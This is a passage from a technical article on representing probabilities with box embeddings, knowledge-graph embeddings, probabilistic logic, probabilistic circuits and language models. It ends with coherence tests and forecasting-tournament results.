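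| 1,182 mammals from WordNet | 1 | 0.851 | 0.934 |
| 1,182 mammals from WordNet | 2 | 0.927 | 0.981 |
| 3,000 random nodes | 1 | 0.015 | 0.058 |
| 3,000 random nodes | 2 | 0.084 | 0.270 |

Gumbel boxes did better throughout but still failed on most of the large tree. A harder version of the WordNet test used only direct links for training and ten false pairs for every true one. On this test, Gumbel boxes raised the F1 score from 45.4 to 51.2 per cent, or from 60.2 to 62.6 per cent with a penalty on large boxes. Order embeddings, which had reached 90.6 per cent accuracy on the easier test, had an F1 score of 43.0 per cent.

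### The cost of negation

Boxes make it easy to compute the probability that many events all occur. The overlap of any number of boxes is itself a box, and its limits in each dimension are the largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit among the boxes. For 20 events in 50 dimensions, finding the overlap takes about 2,000 comparisons. Computing this probability in a Bayesian network can be #P-hard.

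The region outside a box is not a box, so negation takes more computation. One negated event requires one subtraction. In the earlier example, the probability of b without a is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The probability that both are false requires four terms: 1 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.45. For m negated events, there are up to 2ᵐ terms, or about a billion for 30 events. Terms for boxes that do not overlap are zero, so the number of nonzero terms can be much smaller.

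Quickscore, the algorithm for the medical network QMR-DT, has the opposite pattern. Absent findings add little computation, but each present finding can double the number of terms.

A short proof shows that no other formula can avoid this much computation in every case. A logical formula with n variables can be represented in a cube with one dimension per variable, where a coordinate below ½ means that the variable is true. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" is false when x₁ and x₃ are false and x₂ is true, and the points where this happens form a box. If we make such a box for every clause, a random point lies outside all the boxes exactly when its assignment satisfies the formula. Multiplying the probability that a point lies outside all the boxes by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions. Counting solutions is #P-hard, so computing the probability that many events are all false is also #P-hard.

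The proof needs a cube whose number of dimensions grows with the formula. If the number of dimensions d is fixed, we can extend the edges of the m boxes to divide the cube into at most (2m + 1)ᵈ cells, then add up the volumes of the cells outside all the boxes. For 60 negated events in two dimensions, this gives at most 14,641 cells, compared with 2⁶⁰ terms. In 50 dimensions, the maximum is about 10¹⁰⁴ cells. The number of dimensions affects the amount of computation much as treewidth does in a Bayesian network.

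Sampling helps with some of these queries. If we know only that certain events are true, we can draw points directly from the overlap of their boxes and count how many satisfy the rest of the query. Evidence that many events are false can still rule out nearly every sampled point.

Negation also affects training. The usual way to fit a joint distribution is to maximize the probability of complete records, which specify both the true events and the false ones. A WordNet record for "poodle" would have a handful of true concepts and more than 82,000 false ones. Vilnis and colleagues therefore trained on single events and pairs, noting that the likelihood of the full data is usually intractable. Their model defines a probability for every possible world, but those probabilities are not directly compared with data during training.

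Queries with one or two negations remain practical. In *A Geometric Approach to Personalized Recommendation with Set-Theoretic Constraints Using Box Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Boratko and McCallum (2025) represented each user, film and genre as a box to answer requests such as "comedy and not romance". A film's score is the share of its box that lies inside both the user's box and the comedy box, minus the share that also lies inside the romance box. They report results up to 30 per cent better than those of vector-based methods.

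### Distributions that boxes cannot express

Boxes cannot represent some simple distributions. One example is the toss of two fair coins, with three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and exactly one lands heads. Any two of these events can occur together, but all three cannot. Boxes do not allow this, because a theorem in *Helly's Theorem* (2015) states that if every two boxes in a finite set share a point, then all the boxes share a common point.

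A Bayesian network represents the coins exactly with six numbers. Boxes can match the probability of each event and each pair of events by giving each event half of its own dimension in a three-dimensional cube. But the probability of all three events occurring together is then 1/8 instead of zero, and training on pairs would not reveal the error.

Other distributions fit only if there are enough dimensions. Suppose a building has 51 rooms, and each room has one event for its light being on and another for its light being off. The two events for a room must have disjoint boxes, so some dimension has to separate them. Two rooms cannot use the same dimension. Suppose "on" lay entirely to the left of "off" for both rooms. The first room's light can be on while the second room's is off, so the first room's "on" would have to overlap the second room's "off", and would therefore end further right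 than the second room's "on". By the same argument, the second room's "on" would have to end further right than the first room's, which is impossible. The building therefore needs at least 51 dimensions, one more than the WordNet model had.

When each box overlaps only a few others, far fewer dimensions are enough. *Boxicity and Maximum degree* proves that 2Δ² + 2 dimensions can reproduce any pattern of overlaps in which no box overlaps more than Δ others. For Δ = 4, that is 34 dimensions, however many events there are. This result covers which boxes overlap, but not how much they overlap. It also gives no useful limit for WordNet, because the most general concept overlaps all the others.

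A broader limit comes from the number of cells that the box edges create. With 1,000 boxes in 50 dimensions, there are at most 2,001⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁵, cells, and all points in a cell represent the same world. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible worlds, so nearly all of them must have probability zero. A box model with 50 dimensions therefore cannot represent a thousand independent coin tosses, which a Bayesian network can represent easily.

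### Boxes in 2026

Much recent work uses boxes to represent hierarchies and does not need a full joint distribution. *TaxoBell* (Mishra, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) adds new terms to an existing hierarchy, for example by placing "oil spill" under "chemical waste". The researchers still describe training boxes as unstable near their edges. They convert each box into a bell curve, whose overlap with other curves changes smoothly, and report a mean reciprocal rank 19 per cent higher than that of existing methods.

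Kronström, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs*, predicted how fast yeast cells grow with two genes deleted. Their model explained 36.0 per cent of the variation in growth, and 37.7 per cent when training also rewarded boxes that matched the known hierarchies of biological terms. The model also suggested a link between how yeast uses inositol, a sugar-like compound, and how well it resists osmotic stress. A laboratory experiment confirmed the link.

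Another approach tries to guarantee that the boxes obey a set of logical rules. Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *BoxLitE*, proved that for any consistent set of facts and rules in a certain simple language, some boxes satisfy everything the set implies. They find the boxes by convex optimisation, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. To make this possible, they excluded rules that combine two conditions, such as "anything that is both a pet and a bird has wings".

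## One knowledge graph, fifty billion possible facts

WordNet's hierarchy contains one relation, "is a kind of". A knowledge graph contains many relations and stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Such graphs are always incomplete. Link prediction is the task of finding true facts missing from a graph.

A standard test graph is FB15k-237, an extract from Freebase, a large database of general knowledge. *Probabilistic Logic Neural Networks for Reasoning* (Qu and Tang, 2019) lists its size as 14,541 entities, such as people, places and films, and 237 relations. Any entity can be the subject or object of any relation, so there are 14,541 × 237 × 14,541, or about 50 billion, possible facts. Each possible fact is an event that can be true or false, so the number of possible worlds has about 15 billion digits. The graph records 310,116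 facts, about six in a million of those possible, split into 272,115 for training, 17,535 for choosing settings and 20,466 for testing.

### Scoring a fact with vectors

A point embedding gives every entity and every relation a vector, and computes a score for a triple from its three vectors. In TransE, a relation is a shift: adding its vector to the subject's vector should lead to a point near the object. Qu and Tang turn the remaining distance into a number between 0 and 1 with

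f(s, r, o) = σ(γ − ‖x_s + x_r − x_o‖),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function and γ is a constant that the user fixes before training. Suppose Paris is at (1, 2), France at (3, 1) and Spain at (3, 4), and "capital of" is (2, −1). Paris plus "capital of" gives (3, 1), which is exactly France and 3 away from Spain. With γ = 2, France gets 0.88 and Spain 0.27.

ComplEx uses vectors of complex numbers. Loconte, Peharz and colleagues (2023), in *How to Turn Your Knowledge Graph Embeddings into Generative Models*, give its score as

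φ(s, r, o) = Re(s₁r₁ō₁ + … + s_d r_d ō_d).

The bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part, so swapping the two entities in a relation can change the score. Re keeps only the real part of the total. In one dimension, let Anna be 1, Bob be i and "parent of" be i. The score for "Anna is a parent of Bob" is 1 × i × (−i) = 1, and the score for the reverse is i × i × 1 = −1. If all the numbers were real, both directions would get the same score.

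With 1,000 complex dimensions, each of the 14,778 entities and relations needs 2,000 real numbers, for a total of 29.6 million. A table with one probability for each possible fact would need about 1,700 times as many numbers.

### Training and ranking

The graph contains no false facts to learn from, so the training program must create some. In negative sampling, it replaces the subject or object of a recorded fact with a random entity, treats the result as false, and adjusts the vectors to give the recorded fact a higher score. Some of these "false" facts are true but unrecorded. Another common method scores all 14,541 entities as possible objects, converts the scores to probabilities with softmax (taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total), and raises the probability of the recorded object.

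To test a model, researchers hide the object of a test fact, rank all the entities by score, and note the position of the right answer. They then do the same for the subject. They leave out other answers known to be true, so that a model is not marked down for ranking those highly. The usual measures are the mean reciprocal rank and Hits@10, the share of right answers in the top ten. If three right answers come 1st, 4th and 20th, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 ≈ 0.43 and Hits@10 is 67 per cent.

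Training matters as much as the formula. Qu and Tang quote a mean reciprocal rank of 0.247 for ComplEx on FB15k-237 from earlier work, while Loconte and colleagues reached 0.342 with the same formula. Scores have risen little since. The best result in the comparison in *BLADE* (Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues, 2026) was 0.368, from a system that also uses text about the entities.

Short vectors rule out some rankings of the candidate answers. In ComplEx and many other models, the score is a dot product of one vector for the question and one for the candidate answer. If each vector had a single entry, three candidates could appear only in one order or its reverse, so four of the six possible rankings could never occur. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2025) proves that allowing every ranking of 14,541 entities requires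 vectors with at least 14,540 entries.

A particular graph needs far fewer entries. Badreddine and colleagues showed that 1,185 are enough to separate the true objects from the false ones for every subject and relation in FB15k-237. That is close to the sizes in use, but the proof does not show that ComplEx can produce the necessary vectors or that training would find them. They also tried averaging several softmaxes, which removes the limit. Averaging made little difference on FB15k-237, but it raised ComplEx's mean reciprocal rank from 0.806 to 0.836 on a biomedical graph with 93,773 entities.

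### Why a high score is not a probability

A ranking depends only on the order of the scores. In the TransE example, changing γ from 2 to 5 without moving any vector raises the probability for France from 0.88 to 0.99 and for Spain from 0.27 to 0.88. The ranking is the same, but the model now gives Paris an 88 per cent chance of being the capital of Spain.

In an example Loconte and colleagues give from the biomedical graph, ComplEx scored an interaction between the drug loxoprofen and phosphoric acid at 2.3, and one between loxoprofen and the protein COX2 at 1.3. The logistic function turns these scores into 0.91 and 0.79. But in this graph "interacts" can only link drugs and proteins, and phosphoric acid is neither.

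*Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (2019) defines a model as calibrated if its confidence in a triple matches the probability that the triple is true. Whether a model is calibrated depends on which triples we ask about. Suppose a model is calibrated on a set with one random false fact for every true one, and it gives a certain kind of triple a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If we ask about a set with 100 random false facts for every true one, the odds that the same kind of triple is true fall to 9 to 100, a probability of about 0.08.

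Even calibrated scores would not show how facts depend on one another. Qu and Tang write the joint distribution of an embedding model as a product with one factor per fact, which makes all facts independent once the vectors are fixed. If "born in Paris" and "born in Lyon" each have probability 0.5 for the same person, the product gives a 25 per cent chance that both are true and the same chance that neither is. Learning that the person was born in Paris does not change the 0.5 probability that they were born in Lyon.

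### pLogicNet: rules as the model, embeddings as the approximation

A Markov logic network can express this dependence with the rule that nobody has two birthplaces, but the number of clauses is a problem. A rule such as "if x was born in y and y is in z, then x is a citizen of z" has 14,541³, or about three trillion, groundings. In the citation databases, most clauses dropped out because the program could assume that unrecorded authorships were false. It can't safely assume this in an incomplete knowledge graph, where an unrecorded fact may well be true.

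Qu and Tang's system, pLogicNet, still uses a Markov logic network as its model but approximates the answers with TransE. It searches the training facts for rules of four simple kinds, such as "if x is the husband of y, then y is the wife of x", and keeps those that are usually right.

Ideally, training would choose the rule weights that make the recorded facts O most probable. But P(O) is a sum over every combination of values for the unrecorded facts H. Variational training replaces its logarithm with a lower bound:

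log P(O) ≥ E_q[log P(O, H)] − E_q[log q(H)].

Here q is any distribution over the unrecorded facts, and E_q is the average under q. The two sides are equal when q is the true conditional distribution P(H | O). Suppose there is one unrecorded fact. The probability that O holds and the fact is true is 0.3, and the probability that O holds and the fact is false is 0.1. Then P(O) = 0.4, and its logarithm is −0.92. If q gives the fact a probability of 0.5, the bound is −1.06. If q gives it 0.75, the true conditional probability, the bound is −0.92.

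In pLogicNet, TransE supplies q. The system alternates between improving q and improving the weights:

1. For each unrecorded fact under consideration, find the facts that share a ground clause with it. Fill in the unknown ones by sampling from TransE's probabilities.
2. Use the rules to compute the fact's probability given those values.
3. If this probability is above a threshold, give the fact to TransE as a true example, and otherwise as a false one. Train TransE on these examples and the recorded facts.
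4. Hold TransE fixed and adjust the rule weights by pseudo-likelihood, with TransE's probabilities in place of the missing labels.
5. Repeat. Two or three rounds were enough in Qu and Tang's tests.

Considering all 50 billion possible facts would take too long, so pLogicNet includes an unrecorded fact only if a rule implies it from recorded facts. It sets the rules' prediction to 0.5 for every other unrecorded fact, so only TransE's scores distinguish the likely ones from the unlikely ones.

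| Mean reciprocal rank | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Markov logic alone | 0.321 | 0.098 |
| TransE alone | 0.730 | 0.326 |
| pLogicNet, TransE's predictions only | 0.792 | 0.330 |
| pLogicNet, TransE and rules combined | 0.844 | 0.332 |

FB15k is an older version of the graph that has many near-duplicate and inverse relations. Simple rules answer many of its test questions because the training data often contains the same fact in reverse. On FB15k-237, which lacks these relations, the rules added only 0.006 to TransE's score.

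### ExpressGNN: sampling the ground clauses

In *Efficient Probabilistic Logic Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the same lower bound with a different q. Their earlier paper, *Can Graph Neural Networks Help Logic Reasoning?* (2019), compares the options for q. Giving each unrecorded fact its own probability is the most flexible, but would take 50 billion parameters for FB15k-237. Giving each entity its own vector would take far fewer, but the vectors may have to be long.

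Their system, ExpressGNN, computes part of each entity's vector with a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates the vector using the facts the entity appears in. The network's size does not depend on the number of entities, but the network gives the same vector to entities whose surroundings look alike. Suppose A is a friend of E but not of F, while B is a friend of F but not of E. The network gives A and B the same vector, but under the rule "people like their friends", A probably likes E, and we have no such reason to think B does. ExpressGNN therefore adds a separately trained vector for each entity.

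The lower bound contains a term for every ground clause, so ExpressGNN samples a small batch of clauses at each step. Each term is easy to compute because q treats all unrecorded facts as independent (the mean-field assumption, which pLogicNet also makes). For example, the clause "A does not smoke, or A and B are not friends, or B smokes" is false only if A smokes, A and B are friends, and B does not smoke. If the current probabilities are 0.8 that A smokes, 0.5 that they are friends and 0.6 that B smokes, the clause is false with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16, so its expected truth value is 0.84. ExpressGNN multiplies this value by the rule's weight, adds the corresponding terms for log q, and adjusts the network to increase the total for the batch.

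Zhang and colleagues compared it with older inference methods on three small data sets, with every rule weight set to 1. Kinship contains invented families, and the task is to work out who is male. UW-CSE describes a university department, and the task is to predict who advises whom. Cora contains citation records, some of which refer to the same paper. Accuracy is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. A dash means the method ran out of memory or took more than 24 hours.

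| Method | Kinship, 62 people | Kinship, 266 people | UW-CSE, AI group | Time for AI group | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs sampling | 0.53 | – | – | over 24 hours | – |
| Belief propagation | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 408 minutes | – |
| MC-SAT | 0.54 | – | 0.03 | 172 minutes | – |
| Probabilistic soft logic | 1.00 | – | 0.06 | 135 minutes | – |
| ExpressGNN | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 14 minutes | 0.64 |

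All the older methods failed on Cora because the rules produce between 339 billion and 621 billion ground clauses for each of its five parts, even though each part has fewer than 700 entities.

These failures depend on treating every unrecorded fact as unknown. When Zhang and colleagues instead treated unrecorded facts as false, except for the ones to be predicted, all the older methods finished. Probabilistic soft logic then averaged 0.68 on Cora and scored 0.26 on the AI group, both better than ExpressGNN's results without that assumption. Zhang and colleagues explain that the assumption suits these data sets because of how people collected them, but would be unrealistic for Freebase.

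None of the older methods in the table could handle FB15k-237. With 509 rules mined from data, ExpressGNN reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.49, compared with 0.34 for the best embedding model in the test. This result needs caution because the main text describes mining the rules from the training set, but an appendix describes mining them from the "full data". If that included the test facts, the rules would contain information about the answers. The score is also far above 0.368, the best score in the 2026 comparison.

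ExpressGNN had a larger advantage on relations with no training examples, scoring 0.185 while no other method exceeded 0.013. The rules still have to include those relations, so this result applies when someone already knows how a new relation depends on others.

### What the mean-field assumption loses

Suppose a hard rule requires that a person was born in either Paris or Lyon but not both, and there is no other evidence. Each city then has a true probability of 0.5. If q treats the two facts as independent and gives each a probability of 0.5, it gives the impossible world in which both are true a probability of 0.25, which makes the lower bound minus infinity. The bound is highest when q gives one city a probability of 1 and the other 0, so maximising it fully assigns a probability of 1 to a fact whose true probability is 0.5. A rule with a finite weight has a milder effect.

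A user also cannot tell how far the bound is from the true value, because calculating the gap would require the sum that the method avoids. ExpressGNN adds sampling error, and both systems learn their weights by pseudo-likelihood, which tends to be weak on long chains of inference. The published tests measure only how well the systems rank their predictions, not whether the probabilities are calibrated.

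### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit avoids these approximations by using only calculations that a computer can sum exactly. It is a network of input, product and sum units. An input unit looks up a number for one variable, such as an entry in the subject's vector. A product unit multiplies the outputs of other units, and a sum unit adds them, possibly with weights. The final output must never be negative.

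Exact sums require a circuit to be decomposable and smooth. A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of every product unit depend on different variables. The sum of f(subject) × g(object) over all pairs is then the sum of f times the sum of g. A circuit is smooth if the inputs of every sum unit depend on the same variables. Without smoothness, summing over a variable would count some inputs once and others thousands of times. If both conditions hold, we can replace each input unit with its total over all values and run the circuit once. To get a marginal probability, such as the total probability of all triples with France as the object, we fix the object and total only the other inputs.

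Loconte and colleagues noticed that the scores of several embedding models already have this form. The simplest is CP, which multiplies real vectors for the subject, relation and object entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose the entities' subject vectors add up to (3, 4), the relation vectors to (2, 2) and the entities' object vectors to (3, 3). The total score of all possible triples is then 3 × 2 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3 = 42, and a triple with a score of 4 has a probability of 4/42, or about 0.095.

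Ordinary training treats the exponential of the score as the weight of a triple, and the exponential of a sum does not split up in this way. Finding Z for FB15k-237 would therefore mean computing all 50 billion scores. Loconte and colleagues instead use the score itself as the weight, which requires it to be non-negative. They tried two ways of ensuring this:

- Restrict the numbers in the vectors so that no score can be negative. Z then takes time proportional to the number of entities and relations times the length of the vectors.
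- Square the score. This allows negative numbers in the vectors, but Z now has a term for every pair of vector entries, so the time grows with the square of the vector length.

For CP with 1,000 entries per vector, computing Z by squaring takes roughly 30 billion multiplications, while adding up all the scores one by one would take about 50 trillion. Squaring an arbitrary circuit while keeping it decomposable is #P-hard, but these circuits are simple enough to square efficiently.

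The table shows mean reciprocal ranks on FB15k-237. The middle column gives results for models trained to predict one part of a triple from the other two, and the last column for models trained to maximise the exact probability of whole triples.

| Model | Trained on missing parts | Trained on whole triples |
|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.342 | not feasible |
| ComplEx, restricted to be non-negative | 0.214 | 0.205 |
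| ComplEx, squared | 0.334 | 0.300 |
| ComplEx, squared, starting from trained vectors | 0.342 | 0.340 |

The restriction weakens the model because its vectors can no longer cancel each other out. Squaring loses little, but it can turn a very negative score into a high probability. This seldom matters in practice, because trained models give most triples positive scores. On the biomedical graph, the squared version did better than ComplEx (0.858 against 0.829), but on WN18RR, a graph based on WordNet, it did worse (0.420 against 0.471).

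The circuits can also enforce some rules exactly. At the largest vector size, about 0.06 per cent of ComplEx's top answers on the biomedical graph linked the wrong types of entity, as in the loxoprofen example, compared with 0.5 per cent for the squared version. Loconte and colleagues multiplied the squared circuit by another circuit that outputs 1 for permitted triples and 0 for all others. This eliminated the errors while keeping Z exact.

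### Drawing a triple is not describing a world

These circuits define a probability distribution over three variables: a subject, a relation and an object. The probability of a triple is the chance of getting it in a single random draw. The probabilities of all 50 billion triples add up to 1, so even a fact that is certainly true gets a tiny probability. If exactly 310,116 facts were true and all were equally likely to be drawn, each would have a probability of about 0.000003.

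Loconte and colleagues interpret a triple's probability as proportional to the chance that the fact is true. To get that chance, we would have to multiply the triple's probability by the expected number of true facts, which the circuit does not provide. The circuit also does not show how facts depend on one another. Suppose there are only two possible facts. In one case, they are either both true or both false, with equal chances. In another, exactly one is true, and each is equally likely to be the true one. A Markov logic network can distinguish these cases, but the circuit cannot, because each triple has a probability of 0.5 of being drawn in both.

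The computation of Z is short because the circuit has three variables with many values each. A distribution over worlds would need 50 billion true-or-false variables. Other researchers have built circuits over worlds, but only for restricted sets of rules.

### Calibration in 2026

Because of this difference, a circuit's output has to be converted into the probability that a fact is true. Loconte and colleagues tried simple conversions and compared the resulting probabilities with the observed share of true facts. The squared circuits had a smaller calibration error than the original embedding models in 19 of 24 comparisons, but did badly on WN18RR, where the test facts differ from the training facts.

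A more common approach is to correct the scores after training, using a separate set of labelled triples. Temperature scaling divides all scores by a constant. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve from scores to probabilities. Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of true facts among triples with similar scores. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020) notes that earlier studies tested calibration only for judging single triples as true or false. It adds tests that do not assume unrecorded facts are false.

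Shihab and colleagues compared their system, BLADE, with several of these methods on FB15k-237. The table shows the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The harder set contains false facts selected as plausible using a model. RotatE is an embedding model that represents relations as rotations.

| Method | Standard set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| RotatE with temperature scaling | 0.082 | not given |
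| RotatE with histogram binning | 0.023 | 0.052 |
| Squared ComplEx with Platt scaling for each relation | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| BLADE, based on ComplEx | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| BLADE, based on RotatE | 0.018 | 0.036 |

Replacing temperature scaling with histogram binning removes most of RotatE's error, and BLADE lowers the error by only a further 0.005. Every method with results for both sets has about twice the error on the harder one. Shihab and colleagues therefore claim calibration only for the sets they tested, not for all unrecorded facts.

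BLADE also uses variational training, but its q is a distribution over vectors instead of facts. It learns from a language model's ratings of how plausible certain triples are. Without these ratings, its error on the standard set is 0.049. Shihab and colleagues could not rule out that the language model's training data included some of the test facts.

BLADE separates the probability p that a fact is true from the probability ρ that the graph records it if it is true. An unrecorded fact is then true with probability p(1 − ρ) / (1 − pρ). If p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.5, this is 0.67. But from the data we can estimate only how often facts are both true and recorded, which is p × ρ. If p were 0.5 and ρ were 0.8, the product would still be 0.4, but an unrecorded fact would be true with probability 0.17. BLADE therefore has to rely on assumptions about which kinds of facts people tend to record.

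Conformal prediction instead guarantees that the set of answers it returns will contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90 per cent, provided that new questions resemble the ones used to set it up. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (2026) credits a 2025 paper with extending the method to knowledge-graph embeddings. The guarantee covers the set as a whole, so the score of any one answer in it may still be badly calibrated.

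## Language models: probabilities for events described in words

Every model described so far needs a list of possible events before anyone can query it. The list for FB15k-237 has 50 billion entries, but it doesn't include "the rail strike ends before Friday". A language model can take any sentence as input, without a list. Before researchers switched to language models for predicting news events, they still used lists, and built very long ones from short ones.

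### News events built from their parts

*Language Models Can Improve Event Prediction by Few-Shot Abductive Reasoning* (Shi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses data from GDELT, a project that records events from news reports around the world. Each event has a subject, a predicate and an object, as in "Tesla cooperates with Australia". The data includes 2,279 people, groups and states and 20 predicates, so there are 2,279 × 20 × 2,279, or about 104 million, possible event types. It covers seven months of 2022 and contains only 109,000 events, so nearly all of the possible types never occur in it.

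Shi and colleagues represented each event type by joining a vector for its subject, one for its predicate and one for its object, instead of giving each type its own vector. This takes at most 4,578 vectors in total and lets the model score a combination that never appeared in training. The model uses past events to compute a rate for every type at each moment. The probability that the next event is of a certain type is that type's rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

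The sum has only one term per type because the model, like the circuits in the previous section, describes one event at a time rather than a whole world. Even so, Shi and colleagues considered picking the next event from the full list too difficult. In one test, they gave the model the subject and had it rank the 45,580 combinations of predicate and object.

They then used a language model, GPT-3.5, to improve the ranking. It suggested possible causes for each of the best candidates, a search found similar events in the record, and another neural network scored how well those events supported the candidate. In cases where the original model's candidates included the right answer, that answer moved on average from about 40th place to about 20th.

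GPT-3.5's suggested causes named 65,554 different entities, compared with 2,279 on the list, but the prediction still had to come from the list. *Neural Datalog Through Time* (Mei, Qin and colleagues, 2020) had already described this limitation. Its system creates event types from rules such as "X can help Y if X and Y have a relationship", so its number of parameters depends on the number of rules, not the number of event types. But the system has to sum over all possible events, so the list must be finite, and the system cannot add, for example, a child born to two people on the list.

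### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. By the chain rule from the first section, multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text, each given the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole text. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. The model never has to sum over all these texts, because at each step it makes the probabilities of the 100,000 possible next tokens add up to 1.

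These are probabilities of texts, however, and not of the events that the texts describe. "It will rain tomorrow" and "Tomorrow will be wet" describe nearly the same event, but one may be a much more common sentence than the other. To get the probability of rain, we have to ask a question and interpret the output. There are three common ways to do this:

- **Token probabilities.** We ask a yes/no question and look up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. If they are 0.60 and 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, the probability of "yes" is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.
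- **Stated numbers.** We ask for a probability, and the model writes one, such as "0.7".
- **Repeated sampling.** We ask the yes/no question many times and count the answers. If 70 of 100 answers are "yes", the estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.05.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses two of these methods in a game of Twenty Questions. It takes token probabilities from models that answer immediately and stated numbers from models that reason first.

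The methods can give very different results. A model asked whether a fair die will show a six might answer "no" every time, because "no" is the better guess. Repeated sampling would then give a probability of 0 instead of 1/6, since it measures how much the model's answers vary, which may not match how uncertain the event is.

With any of these methods, answering a query takes one or more runs of the model. A longer query takes more computation, but the number of other events someone could ask about does not affect the amount.

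### Answers that contradict each other

A language model computes each probability in a separate run, and nothing guarantees that the results are consistent. A Bayesian network avoids this problem by computing all its probabilities from one joint distribution, and the boxes described in an earlier section avoid it through their geometry. If a language model assigns a probability of 0.6 to both "the price will rise" and "the price will not rise", the two add up to 1.2. Someone who trusted both numbers would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the price rises, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. They would spend $1.20 and get back $1, losing 20 cents whatever the price did.

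A language model can also give a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts. Suppose it gives "there will be a train strike in May" a probability of 0.15 and "there will be a train strike in May over pay" 0.20. The second event cannot happen without the first, so no joint distribution is consistent with both probabilities.

It is easy to check whether two of a language model's answers are coherent, meaning that some joint distribution matches the stated probabilities. Checking a large set is NP-hard in general, because it includes the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. If we give every clause of the formula a probability of 1, a matching joint distribution exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

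### Recovering probabilities from embeddings

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for more coherent probabilities inside the model. They paired questions about dice, such as "What is the probability of rolling a 5 on a 6-sided die?", with their complements, in this case the probability of rolling a number other than 5. They used 1,728 pairs for training and 480 for testing, and the test pairs had combinations of dice absent from training.

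For each question, they took the vector that Gemma-2-9b, a small open model from Google, computes just before it chooses its first output token. They then trained a second neural network on these vectors in two alternating steps:

1. Compress the vector to ten numbers, and reconstruct the original vector from them.
2. Reverse the sign of the first number, keep the other nine, and reconstruct the vector of the complementary question.

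A question and its complement can therefore differ only in the sign of the first number, z. Log odds also change sign when an event is replaced by its complement, so Zhu and colleagues converted z to a probability with the logistic function from the previous section. Ignoring a scaling constant, z = −1.61 gives 0.167, and z = 1.61 gives 0.833. The training used neither the true probabilities nor those Gemma states.

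The table shows the results on the test questions. Incoherence is the average distance between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities.

| Method | Incoherence | Correlation with true probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, each divided by the sum of the pair | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from the vectors | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Stated after reasoning, both questions in one prompt | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

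The recovered probabilities are much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. A mean squared error of 0.101 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.32, which is large for a probability. Simple division makes the stated probabilities at least as coherent as the recovered ones, without a second neural network. The best results came from putting both questions in one prompt and letting the model reason before answering.

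With Llama-3.1-8b, another small open model, the method reduced incoherence on the training questions from 0.24 to 0.07, but mean squared error rose from 0.097 to 0.113. Coherence alone is a weak requirement, since a model that always answered ½ would satisfy the complement rule.

The method also cannot determine which sign of z means "likely", because reversing the sign for every question would fit the training data equally well. When Zhu and colleagues used vectors from some of Gemma's earlier layers, the recovered probabilities had a strong negative correlation with the true ones. A user needs at least a few questions with known answers to notice such a reversal. Questions about dice have known answers, but a short program can compute those probabilities exactly. Zhu and colleagues did not test events with unknown probabilities, and they left conjunctions for future work.

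### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tournaments test probability estimates for events whose probabilities nobody can calculate. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems ("bots") with professional forecasters on questions about the coming months. It reports that 173 bots took part in the spring 2026 season, which had 297 scored questions.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots that summer by only 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The table shows how the bots' score against the professionals has changed. A score of zero would mean that the bots and professionals did equally well.

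| Season | Score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Human professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the previous season. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, another benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

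De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that forecasting agents "now understand probabilities add to 100%". An average score per question cannot confirm this, because each forecast is scored separately. If a tournament asks whether a government will fall, but not whether it will survive, a bot's answer to the second question never affects its score. Accuracy does limit incoherence among the questions asked. If the forecasts that the government will fall and that it will survive are each within 0.05 of the true probability, their sum is within 0.1 of 1.

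Even coherent forecasts for separate events leave most of the joint distribution unspecified. Suppose a party has a 50 per cent chance of winning each of ten seats. Given those same ten forecasts, its chance of winning all ten is 1 in 1,024 if the results are independent, but 1 in 2 if the national mood makes every seat go the same way.

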